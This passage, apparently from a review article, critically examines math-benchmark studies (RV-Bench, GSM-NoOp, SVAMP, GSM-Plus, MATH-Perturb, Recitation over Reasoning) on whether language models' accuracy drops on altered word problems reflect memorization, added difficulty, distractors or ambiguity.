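These re-analyses reduce the original finding to an average drop of about 5 points in small open models, partly due to larger numbers. Copied solution patterns are the best remaining explanation for the drop in two models, but arithmetic better explains the drop in the model where it was by far the largest. The evidence doesn't support a general conclusion that language models can only replicate steps from their training data. All 20 models in the new study have at most 27 billion weights and date from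 2024 or earlier. Of the larger models in the original study, GPT-4o did equally well on the originals and the variants, and o1-mini did slightly better on the variants.

### Harder problems and newer models

RV-Bench applies the same method to harder problems. Hong, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions* (2025), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. They wrote 230 programs that generate problems, half based on the MATH test set and half on mathematical exercises from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. They rewrote the LeetCode exercises as ordinary mathematics problems, a form in which models are unlikely to have seen them. Each program generated five variants, 1,150 in all, and the researchers adjusted the numbers by hand to keep the difficulty close to the original.

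All 33 models did worse on the variants from both sources, by 4 to 18 points. Here are five of them, in percent:

| | MATH originals | MATH variants | All five variants right | LeetCode originals | LeetCode variants | All five variants right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97.4 | 92.5 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 92.5 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 72.2 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o | 83.5 | 76.7 | 57.4 | 61.7 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
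| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 87.8 | 72.7 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 37.9 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.4 | 46.4 | 25.2 | 33.0 | 27.1 | 7.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the largest drop on the MATH problems, 15.1 points. Memorization of the original problems is a plausible cause, since a model with the same name could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word, as described in an earlier section. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B dropped even more, 16.9 points, on the LeetCode problems.

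The average drop across all 33 models is also similar for the two sets, at 9.9 points on the MATH problems and 9.8 on the LeetCode ones. If memorizing the original text were the main cause, the drop should be much smaller on the LeetCode problems, which the researchers had newly reworded. Models may still recognise a LeetCode exercise from its usual numbers, since the site's examples and solutions are public. If they don't, the variants must be harder in some way that the manual adjustment missed. The researchers report no significant increase in calculation errors on the variants, so the extra difficulty would have to come from something else.

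DeepSeek-R1's mistakes are concentrated in a few problems. It solved all 115 MATH originals and got 43 of the 575 variants wrong. For seven of the problems, it solved at most one of the five variants, so these seven account for at least 28 of the 43 mistakes. Random slips would be spread more evenly. DeepSeek-R1 may have memorized these seven originals, or their variants may be much harder or have faulty reference answers. The grading also requires an exact text match, so a right answer in an unexpected form counts as wrong. Checking whether other strong models and people fail on the same seven problems would help decide between these explanations.

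Hong, Wu and colleagues conclude that models are better at the kinds of problem they have trained on, and that repeated attempts can reveal abilities that a single attempt misses. On the LeetCode variants, the small model Llama-3.2-3B got 26.7% right with one attempt and 56.5% right at least once in ten attempts. It therefore gets some problems right on one attempt and wrong on another. But scoring over ten attempts also counts lucky guesses as successes, and these are quite likely when the answer is a small whole number.

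### Keeping the new numbers small

A more direct way to deal with large numbers is to avoid them. That was the aim of the June 2026 study *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, which also replaces hand-made templates with an automatic procedure. In its main example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, 72 in total. The procedure has four steps:

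1. A language model writes the solution as a formula, here a + a/d with a = 48 and d = 2. A program checks that the formula gives the known answer.
2. The language model decides which numbers can change and within what limits, and then proposes new ones, such as a = 30 and d = 5.
3. A program puts them into the formula and gets the new answer, 30 + 30/5 = 36.
4. The language model lists the exact phrases to replace, and a program replaces them. "Half as many" becomes "a fifth as many".

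The last step is the hardest because a problem may mention the same quantity twice. If a problem gives the chairs "a capacity of two people each" and later repeats that the rest had two people each, changing only the first phrase produces a problem that no longer matches its answer. A final check is meant to catch such cases. After all the checks, 39% of the GSM8K problems remained, compared with 94% for MAWPS and 96% for MultiArith, two collections of shorter and more regular word problems.

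As explained earlier, the study overstates how much its three models lost on GSM8K. A smaller drop probably remains for at least some of them. Larger numbers are a less likely cause of this drop than they were in GSM-Symbolic. Faulty variants are more likely, since nobody checked all 732 problems by hand and the editing went wrong most often on GSM8K's long stories. Some failures may not be mathematical, because long answers were sometimes cut off or hard for the grading program to read. This may also help explain why DeepSeek-R1 solved only 83% of the unaltered GSM8K problems.

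On the shorter problems, the new numbers did no visible harm:

| | MultiArith originals | MultiArith variants | MAWPS originals | MAWPS variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 98.8 | 100 | 95.9 | 98.8 |
| Gemma4 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 94.5 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.7 | 98.2 | 88.4 | 96.6 |

The scores go up because the variants come only from problems that GPT-OSS had solved. Even so, it solved all 570 MultiArith variants, and a model that had only memorized the original answers would have failed nearly all of them.

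## Can models ignore an added detail that should not matter?

The largest drops in accuracy in the GSM-Symbolic study came from adding one distractor (an irrelevant statement) to each problem. Whether a distractor preserves the correct answer is disputed. The rules of algebra guarantee that renaming x to k doesn't change the answer, but the irrelevance of a detail in a story is only the test designer's judgment. A careful reader may disagree and give a different answer without making a mathematical mistake.

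### Irrelevant sentences in 2023

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, an early test of this kind. It contains 58,052 problems, each made by using a template to add one sentence to one of 100 GSM8K problems. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. The added sentence might be about her neighbour, who travels 8 kilometres to the bus station every day.

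Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 altered ones. Part of this drop comes from selection, because the researchers chose originals that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. On a larger set without this selection, Codex solved only 60.3% with the same prompt. Comparing two kinds of added sentence avoids this selection effect. Codex solved 80.7% of the problems when the added sentence was off topic (about a shoe size, for example) and 63.1% when it was close to the topic.

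Almost everyone would agree that the neighbour's journey doesn't affect the number of tickets, so this detail did distract Codex. Codex scored somewhat higher (77.8%) when the prompt included an instruction that it could ignore irrelevant information. A solved example containing a distractor helped about as much (76.8%).

### GSM-NoOp

Mirzadeh and colleagues wanted distractors that were harder to dismiss, so they expanded their GSM-Symbolic templates with statements that seem relevant but require no mathematical operation. They called the resulting dataset GSM-NoOp. In their main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

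| | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1 | 22.4 | 59.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |

The paper's widely quoted drop of "up to 65%" is for Phi-3-mini, measured in percentage points from its score on the original GSM8K problems. Chance can't explain drops this large. A re-analysis in ICLR Blogposts found few significant drops when only names and numbers changed, but it found a significant drop for every model on GSM-NoOp.

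Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried to fix these failures by putting better examples in the prompt. They gave some models eight solved versions of the same question, with different numbers and no distractor. A few weaker models improved a lot, but others scored about the same. They also tried eight examples from other GSM-NoOp questions, with solutions that ignored the distractor. These did not help Llama-3-8B and made Phi-3 slightly worse.

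The researchers conclude that the models have a problem too deep for examples to fix. But eight solved copies of a question are an easy pattern to follow, so, as ICLR Blogposts points out, the result may show that the models are also poor at matching patterns. Unlike the copies, the GSM-NoOp examples show what to do with the added statement, so a model that was merely unsure what the questioner wanted should have learned from them. Those examples didn't help, which is evidence that the statement truly distracted at least these two small models.

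### Is the detail really irrelevant?

The answer 190 is hard to dispute because small kiwis are still kiwis. Other GSM-NoOp problems are less clear. In one, a customer buys 10 loaves of sourdough at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $90 − $30 = $60. o1-preview and o1-mini compared only the items left after the donation and got $63 − $24 = $39. The donation doesn't change what the customer paid, but it appears in the question as a condition, so a reader could reasonably think it should affect the answer.

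The models' mistake is harder to defend in a problem about what Liam must pay for school supplies today. The problem gives current prices and adds that everything cost 10% less a year ago because of inflation. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024), in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, give a general reason for such readings. People write mathematics for other people, so even a detail with no logical role can affect how a reader interprets a problem. School problems mostly contain only what the solver needs, which makes an extra number look like something to use. Their experiments are about the order of equations and proofs, so they don't test whether this is why distractors mislead models.

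Designers also want distractors to be plausible without changing the answer. These goals conflict because the more plausible a distractor is, the more likely it is that some careful reader will think it matters. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), for example, generates distractors with a prompt for text that is "plausible and consistent with the problem's topic and style" but leaves the answer unchanged.

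### An audit of new distractors

A replication in 2026 tried to measure how much of the drop comes from disputable details. GSM-NoOp was never public, so the researchers made their own version. They took 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, ten from each of the 100 templates, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a distractor for each, with the three published examples as a guide. This gave 945 usable problems. Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then labelled every distractor as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. The main analysis kept only the 117 (12.4%) that GPT-5.5 labelled truly irrelevant.

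One accepted distractor was "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls", which changes no count. A rejected one added "though last month they were on sale for €12 each" after an item's price. Another said that a review had turned three of a basketball player's three-pointers into two-pointers, which plausibly changes the player's total and would then make the supposedly correct answer wrong.

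The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the unaudited problems, the drops were about as large as in the original study. On the audited problems, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero under either auditor. The researchers conclude that the models had reasonably judged that the added information might matter.

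With 117 problems and an accuracy of about 95%, the margin of error is roughly 4 points, or more if a model tends to get problems from the same template all right or all wrong. Accuracy could therefore still drop slightly, but not by 30 points. The other auditor kept 36% of the distractors, about 340 problems, which would reduce the margin to about 2 points.

The two auditors agreed only weakly. Their *kappa*, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32. It is defined as

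κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share expected by chance. If this figure refers to the decision to keep or reject a distractor, the auditors agreed in about 73% of cases, compared with 61% by chance. Claude Opus would then have kept about 102 of GPT-5.5's 117. With one auditor keeping three times as many distractors as the other, kappa could not have been higher than about 0.40. Most of the disagreement would therefore be about how much doubt to tolerate, which is less worrying than two unrelated sets of judgements.

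A more serious concern is that the audit may have removed the hardest distractors along with the ambiguous ones. Both auditors are language models. If language models tend to use any nearby number in a calculation, the auditors will treat a distractor's number as usable and label the distractor ambiguous. The audit would then remove the problems that models fail, whatever the reason for the failure.

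Some of the labels look too strict. GPT-5.5 accepted "In February, Luis had taken 3 unpaid days off" because the question was about a later period. Last month's sale price is also from an earlier period, so someone asked for the cost at today's price could ignore it too. The 828 rejected problems probably include many like this.

Claude Opus also wrote the distractors, served as an auditor and took the test. Its distractors may be easier than those of Mirzadeh and colleagues. The scoring could have exaggerated the drop on the unaudited problems because it treated the last number in a response as the answer. It would have marked a model wrong for correctly answering 190 and then adding that the 5 small kiwis still count.

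The audit makes it hard to treat a large drop in accuracy on problems with unchecked distractors as proof of faulty reasoning. But it doesn't show that ambiguity caused the whole drop, because nobody asked people how they understood the rejected problems.

### Distractors that people selected or checked

Large drops also occur when people choose the distractors. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt GSM-NoOp by having Claude Opus 4.7 propose three clauses for each template and picking one by hand. For comparison, they wrote neutral clauses that mention the same numbers in a purely descriptive way, and others with no digits at all. These are the drops from GSM-Symbolic, in points, when the models wrote out their steps:

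| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5-14B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, without digits | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Neutral, with the distractor's numbers | 5.2 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
| Distractor | 17.1 | 15.6 | 30.3 |

Clauses without digits hardly lowered the scores, so extra length did almost no harm. Neutral clauses with numbers lowered them by 2 to 8 points, although a purely descriptive number gives a reader little reason to use it. These drops are therefore better evidence of distraction than the larger ones in the last row. The additional drop in that row could come from either distraction or ambiguity, especially as Qu and Gomes selected clauses plausible enough to distract.

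They also traced Llama-3.3-70B's failures to the layers where it selects which operations to perform. When they doubled the output of 134 *attention heads* (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) in those layers, the model solved 51% of the problems it had failed, compared with 19% when they doubled the output of a similar number of heads in other layers. This helps locate where the model commits to using the detail, but a model that reasonably believed the detail mattered would also plan an operation with it.

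Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *DAGGER*, added distractors to word problems in Bangla. They kept 3,685 problems, with an average of 2.7 distractors each, after GPT-4.1 and a native speaker with mathematical training confirmed that each answer was unchanged. Ordinary models with 3 to 12 billion weights lost up to 41 points, and two small reasoning models lost 14 to 20.

The test has three kinds of distractor, illustrated here with the earlier problem in which Ana has 12 pencils and gives 5 to Ben:

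| Kind of distractor | Illustration | Error rate, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of object, belonging to someone else | Ana's sister has 9 pencils. | 46–94% |
| A different property of the object | Each pencil is 15 cm long. | 24–81% |
| An event with no net effect | Ana planned to buy 3 more but didn't. | 27–86% |

Ambiguity is a poor explanation for errors on the last kind, because the text states that the purchase never happened. The error rates include problems that a model would have failed anyway, but even the lowest rate, 27%, is well above the best model's error rate of about 18% on the original problems. Small models can thus fail to ignore clearly irrelevant details. These results provide less evidence about GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6, which did well on the audited distractors.

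Another approach is to decide what is relevant before writing the word problem. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) represents a problem as a graph of quantities that depend on one another, finds the path that leads to the answer, and adds distractors only off that path. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of distractors grew. The graph guarantees that the added quantities are unnecessary, although the text generated from it could still be unclear.

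### What would settle the question?

A decisive test would need people to judge the distractors before any model sees the problems. They could start from the four-step scale in *Cutting Through the Noise* (2024), which runs from added numbers that don't affect the solution to ones that make the original answer wrong. Several people should rate each problem independently, without knowing the intended answer. They should also solve it, because people sometimes fall for irrelevant details too. Anyone who subtracts the small kiwis should then be asked whether those kiwis still count, since a person who defends the subtraction has read the problem differently rather than made a slip.

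The researchers should then keep the disputed problems and report results on them separately. If models fail mainly on problems where people disagree about whether the detail matters, ambiguity is the likely cause. If they also fail where everyone agrees that it is irrelevant, the detail is distracting them. This approach would keep hard but clear distractors in the test, which the 2026 audit could not ensure.

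Each model should answer the original problem, a version with the distractor, and a version with a neutral clause that has the same numbers. Some runs should include a warning that some of the information may be unnecessary, as suggested in ICLR Blogposts. If the warning removes most of the drop in accuracy, the model can solve the problem but was treating every detail as relevant.

The test would also have to be larger than the audited set. If adding a distractor changes whether the model answers correctly in 5% of pairs, detecting a 3-point gap would take about 430 independent problems by Miller's formula, and GSM-Symbolic has only 100 templates.

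## Do models notice when a small edit calls for a different method?

A careful solver ignores distractors but has to notice small edits that make the old solution wrong. The last version of the pencil problem is an easy example, because the word "left" no longer calls for subtraction. Researchers first made edits like this to grade-school problems and later to competition mathematics.

### Changed operations in simple word problems

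Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, suspected that the best programs of the time relied on superficial patterns. They deleted the question from each test problem, leaving only the story. The most accurate program, Graph2Tree, still answered 64.4% of the problems in the ASDiv-A collection correctly, compared with 82.2% when the question was included.

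A cruder program that ignored the order of the words solved 51.2% of the same collection, often by relying on a single word. In one problem, John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses. The program relied entirely on the word "every", multiplied, and correctly got 24. In an altered version, John delivers 3 letters at every house and 24 letters in all, and the question is how many houses he visits. The program multiplied again and got 72 instead of 8. Patel and colleagues claim only that such a program can do well on the usual tests, not that better programs work this way.

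A solver can sometimes guess a deleted question from the rest of the problem, so correct answers are weaker evidence of memorization than they may seem. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, repeated the test on GSM8K with newer models. The models still got 20% to 40% of the answers right, which the researchers suggest is due to memorization or pattern matching. But in one of their examples, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. Most people would guess that the missing question asks for his profit.

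Patel and colleagues then altered 100 problems by hand in nine ways to make SVAMP, a set of 1,000 problems with at most two operations each. In one original problem, Jack has 8 pens and gives 3 to Mary, so he has 8 − 3 = 5 left. In the altered version, Mary gives 3 pens to Jack, so he has 8 + 3 = 11. The model Graph2Tree solved only 43.8% of SVAMP.

These problems were sometimes hard for reasons other than a changed operation. Patel and colleagues report Graph2Tree's score with each kind of edit left out, and from this we can work out its score on each kind. It solved about 28% of the problems with a changed question and 26% of those with an added irrelevant detail, which doesn't change the operation. But it solved about 74% of the problems that swap the known and unknown quantities, even though the swap usually changes the operation (from multiplication to division, for instance). Patel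 and colleagues attribute this higher score to the swapped problems looking almost exactly like ones in the training data.

*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) makes similar edits to GSM8K. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. One edit adds an operation by having Janet also use two eggs for a hair mask, so she makes $14. Another reverses the problem by giving the $18 and asking for the price of an egg.

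On a sample of 120 problems, GPT-3.5 solved 74.2% of the originals, 70.3% of the variants with changed numbers and 57.1% of those with an added or reversed operation. In one problem, GPT-3.5 confused "leave" with "return" and used the wrong operation, as a solver relying on a poor keyword rule might. But an added operation also makes the solution longer, which could explain some of the drop even if the model used no shortcut.

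A distractor in *GSM-Plus* looks almost the same as the added operation. In one example, Janet also feeds two eggs to her parrot, but a neighbour replaces them, so she still makes $18. A model that subtracts every new quantity would get this version wrong and the hair-mask version right, while a model that ignores every new sentence would do the opposite. Most open models did much worse on both kinds of edit than on the original problems, so neither habit alone can explain the results.

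### Simple and hard edits to competition problems

*MATH-Perturb* distinguishes changes of method from changes of numbers alone. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds took 279 problems from the hardest of MATH's five levels and edited each in two ways. A *simple* edit is a method-preserving perturbation, usually a change of numbers. A *hard* edit makes the original method fail. Both edits had to change the answer while altering as little of the text as possible.

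The two kinds of edit look about equally small. When a program searched the 279 originals for the closest match to an edited problem, it nearly always ranked the correct original first, even for the hard edits. A second annotator checked every answer. The researchers also reviewed every problem on which OpenAI's o1-mini disagreed with the annotators, and confirmed the annotators' answers.

The models had to work without running code. Here are some of the scores, in percent:

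| | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8 | 77.4 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Simple edits had little effect on the scores of the strongest models. The hard edits lowered the scores of all the models in the table by 14 to 28 points, which is too much to be chance. Even without pairing each edited problem with its original, o1-mini's drop of 15.8 points is more than five standard errors. The paper's summary gives o1-mini's drop as 16.49 points because it measures from the score on the simple edits. This baseline is sensible because the simple versions also have new answers, which a model can't have memorized from the originals.

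### Two mistakes in detail

In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation. The solver must find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people out of ten. Ten of these are consecutive, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

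In the hard edit, the three people present in a specific order. The first and second presenters must sit next to each other, and so must the second and third. The three must therefore be consecutive, as before, but the second presenter must also be the one in the middle. Each of the three is equally likely to present second, so the probability is

1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly inferred that the conditions put all three people in consecutive seats, and it gave the probability of that, 1/12, as its answer. But consecutive seats are not enough, because if the middle person presents first, the second and third presenters sit on either side of that person and not next to each other.

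*MATH-Perturb* presents this mistake as memorization combined with faulty reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the problem in 10 of 20 attempts and made this mistake in three of the ten it failed. So the model could notice the change and usually didn't make this mistake. Someone who had never seen the original problem could also make it, by confusing a necessary condition with a sufficient one.

The second example involves rounding. The symbol ⌊x⌋ stands for x rounded down to a whole number. The original problem asks for all integers n with ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, and the only solution is 5. The hard edit asks for the smallest integer n with

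⌊n²/9⌋ − ⌊n/3⌋² = 2.

The original method splits the integers into even and odd. The new problem requires three cases, one for each remainder when n is divided by 3, and the solutions are 10 and 13. o1-mini gave the right answer, 10, in 15 of 20 attempts. In the other five, it listed both solutions instead of only the smallest.

The researchers count these five failures as memorization of what the original problem asked for. That is possible, but a solver can also overlook the word "smallest", as o1-mini did, without remembering the original problem. Because o1-mini noticed that it needed a new method and carried it out correctly, this example doesn't show a model applying an old method where it no longer works.

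### Showing the original solution

If a model tends to copy familiar methods, putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt should make this worse. *MATH-Perturb* includes such a test, with these results in percent:

| | Simple edit, no example | Simple edit, original shown | Hard edit, no example | Hard edit, original shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 95.0 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
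| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.4 | 88.2 | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 77.1 | 39.4 | 43.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 49.5 |
| MetaMath-13B | 7.5 | 11.1 | 5.7 | 3.6 |

The example helped much more with the simple edits, where a model can reuse the solution directly. On the hard edits, 12 of the 18 models improved, three stayed the same and three got worse.

The paper's summary nevertheless warns that the example amplifies the blind use of old methods. The evidence is the problems that a model solved without the example but failed with it. GPT-4o had 31 of these and 41 that it solved only with the example, while o1-mini had 24 of each. But a model's answers also change when it tries the same problem again, as they did over the 20 attempts at the seating and rounding problems. With the example, o1-mini failed about 11% of the hard problems it had solved without it, and a second run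 without the example might have produced many of the same failures.

As a more useful control, the researchers also gave models an unrelated problem from the same subject with its solution. On the hard edits, 14 of the 15 models compared did better with the original than with the unrelated example. GPT-4o scored 43.0% with the original and 37.3% with the unrelated example, and o1-mini scored 78.5% and 76.0%. The original may still mislead a model on particular problems, but on average it helped more than it misled.

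### Unnoticed change or harder problem?

The hard edits are also designed to make the problems more difficult. The annotators' instructions called for "deeper math understanding and harder problem-solving skills". Common edits raised the degree of a polynomial, made a number too large for trying every case, or removed a symmetry that had simplified the original. A solver who noticed every change would still lose points, so the score gap reflects both the added difficulty and any failure to notice that the method must change.

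Reading the wrong solutions helps to separate the two. For each model, the researchers looked at the hard problems it had failed despite solving at least one of the easier versions. They inspected 20 errors and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization. The other errors included calculation mistakes, missed cases and unjustified claims.

o1-mini had 56 hard problems of this kind. If the inspected errors are typical, memorization accounts for about 40% of them, or 22 problems. That is 8 points, half of the gap. Because the sample has only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the 40% runs from about 19% to 64%, or from 4 to 13 points. Classifying the errors also takes some judgement, as the rounding problem shows. A reader who knows the original problem may wrongly attribute a mistake to its influence.

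Counting repeated answers requires less judgement. Of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers to the hard edits, 9 matched the correct answer to the original problem, as did 14 of GPT-4o's 169. Some of these matches may be coincidences, since many answers are small whole numbers. The count also misses cases where a model applies the old method to the new numbers and gets a new wrong answer. The annotators could have caught these by working out in advance what answer, if any, the old method would give for each hard edit. A model that often gave that answer would probably be using the old method.

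A control set of equally hard, unrelated problems, with no well-known easier versions that a model could confuse them with, would help more. If o1-mini also solved 78% of them, difficulty alone could account for its score on the hard edits. If it solved 90%, the resemblance to a familiar problem would probably be lowering its score on the hard edits by about 12 points. The comparison needs a fair measure of difficulty, such as the share of skilled people who solve each problem in a fixed time.

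Researchers could also avoid having to match problems for difficulty by rewriting the hard ones. The seating problem could become one about lamps in a ring that light up in a certain order, which would keep the mathematics but bear little resemblance to the original text. If models did better on the rewritten version, the resemblance must have misled them. A lack of improvement would be harder to interpret, because models might still recognise the structure.

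*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) varies both the kind of change and the difficulty of the task, and measures how often an altered reasoning step leads to an error in the answer. Across 28,584 altered chains of thought, difficulty had a far larger effect than the kind of change. This result may not apply to *MATH-Perturb*, because the study altered the models' reasoning instead of the problems. The same design would apply, though, and could provide the missing comparison.

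*RIDE* (2025) deliberately makes competition problems harder, using item response theory, which estimates how hard questions are from the answers of many test-takers. On altered AIME problems, GPT-5 fell from 93.3% to 86.7% and Claude 4.1 Opus from 53.3% to 36.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 90%. On the easier AMC problems, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved everything before and after the change. An AIME set has only 30 problems, so GPT-5's drop is probably two problems. GPT-5 also helped remove faulty problems from the test, which may have favoured it. Any drop could come entirely from the intended increase in difficulty.

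### A sign of contamination

The simple edits provide better evidence about memorization because they don't call for a new method. *MATH-Perturb* took 164 of its problems from the training split of MATH and 115 from the test split. The same annotators edited both groups under the same rules, so any accidental increase in difficulty should affect both about equally. These are the scores on the originals and the simple edits, in percent:

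| | Training split, original | Training split, simple edit | Test split, original | Test split, simple edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 35.4 | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 51.2 | 44.5 | 33.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.1 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8 | 57.3 | 67.0 | 60.0 |

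MetaMath-13B is an open model fine-tuned on rewritten problems from GSM8K and MATH. On the training split, it solved 53 of the originals (32.3%) but only 12 of the simple edits. On the test split, it solved 6 originals and 9 simple edits, a difference that could easily be chance. Once the numbers changed, it did about equally badly on both splits, so its score on the training originals must come largely from having seen those problems or close copies of them.

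MetaMath-13B's developers used the training split for its intended purpose. Its problems became contaminated only when *MATH-Perturb* used them as test problems. But the combined scores alone, 21.2% on the originals and 7.5% on the simple edits, might lead a reader to conclude that MetaMath-13B had trouble with new numbers in general.

The other 17 models show the same pattern more weakly, losing an average of 3.0 points on the training split and 0.3 on the test split. A few differ, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lost slightly more on the test split.

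Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 9.1 points on the training split and 4.3 on the test split. Comparing these drops can't detect contamination that affects both splits equally. A model with this name could complete many MATH test problems word for word, so the test split may be contaminated too.

Contamination also makes the hard edits look more damaging. On the training split, Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.1% on the originals and 11.0% on the hard edits, a gap of 34 points. The gap between the simple and hard edits is 24 points, so about 10 points of the drop are not due to the change of method.

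### Puzzles with a changed condition

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids the problem of difficulty by using elementary puzzles. Seventeen annotators collected the puzzles from blogs and children's puzzle books, then changed a condition in each so that the solution would be completely different. The resulting Chinese benchmark has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images.

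In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2 hours and 18 minutes. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. The altered problem needs no calculation, so harder arithmetic can't explain a model's failure on it.

Each model tried every problem five times, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The table also includes a test with a notice, which told the model that the problem was correct and that it should follow the literal wording. The scores are in percent:

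| | Original | Altered | Altered, with notice | Altered, with original shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 | 28.4 |
| o3-mini | 86.0 | 24.9 | 31.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 | 32.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 | 29.5 |

The average drop across all the models was 52 points. Reasoning models did better than others on the originals but not on the altered problems, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.8% without a long chain of thought and 25.1% with one. Yan and colleagues chose originals that strong models could solve, which somewhat inflates the scores on the originals, but that can't produce a gap of more than 50 points.

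A model might notice the change but take it for a typing error, since someone who asks when two cars will meet presumably expects them to meet. The notice was meant to prevent this, but it reduced the average drop only from 52 to 47 points. It also made some models too literal. With the notice, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 81.9% to 44.4%, and models sometimes refused to judge whether a game was fair because the problem hadn't defined "fair". The notice therefore changed how the models read problems in general, but for most of them, mistaking the edit for a typing error doesn't seem to be the main cause of the drop.

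Yan and colleagues also report that o1 failed the car problem in English. But in their translation the cars "travel in the opposite directions", which could also describe two cars driving towards each other. The Chinese wording is clear, so the ambiguity affects only the translated example.

Thirty-two of the altered text problems have no solution, and models did especially badly on these. o1 recognised 13.8% of them and DeepSeek-R1 3.1%. With the notice and one solved example of an impossible problem, GPT-4.5 rose from 13.1% to 58.1%, so it could often recognise impossible problems once told that they might occur. DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11.3%. The impossible problems don't explain the whole drop, because o1 still solved only about 34% of the other altered problems.

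Showing the original problem and its solution helped a little, as it did in *MATH-Perturb*. Five examples of other altered problems raised o1's score to 43.9%, so some of the failures came from not expecting a trick, but o1 still got more than half of the problems wrong. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that brain teasers often trick people too, so the scores of people who know the original puzzles would be a useful comparison.

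The image problems suggest that recognising a puzzle can hurt a model's performance on an altered version. One picture shows several identical diamonds that shade from light to dark. The original question asks whether the whole picture seems to get darker from top to bottom, which it does because of a well-known illusion. The altered question asks whether each diamond gets darker from top to bottom, and the answer is no. When the image problems were altered, GPT-4o's score fell from 87.0% to 14.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 63.2% to 38.2%. Yan and colleagues found that the OpenAI models with the largest drops were much more likely to name the illusion in their responses. Naming it helped with the original question, but it may have led the models to answer the altered one from memory.

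### Newer models

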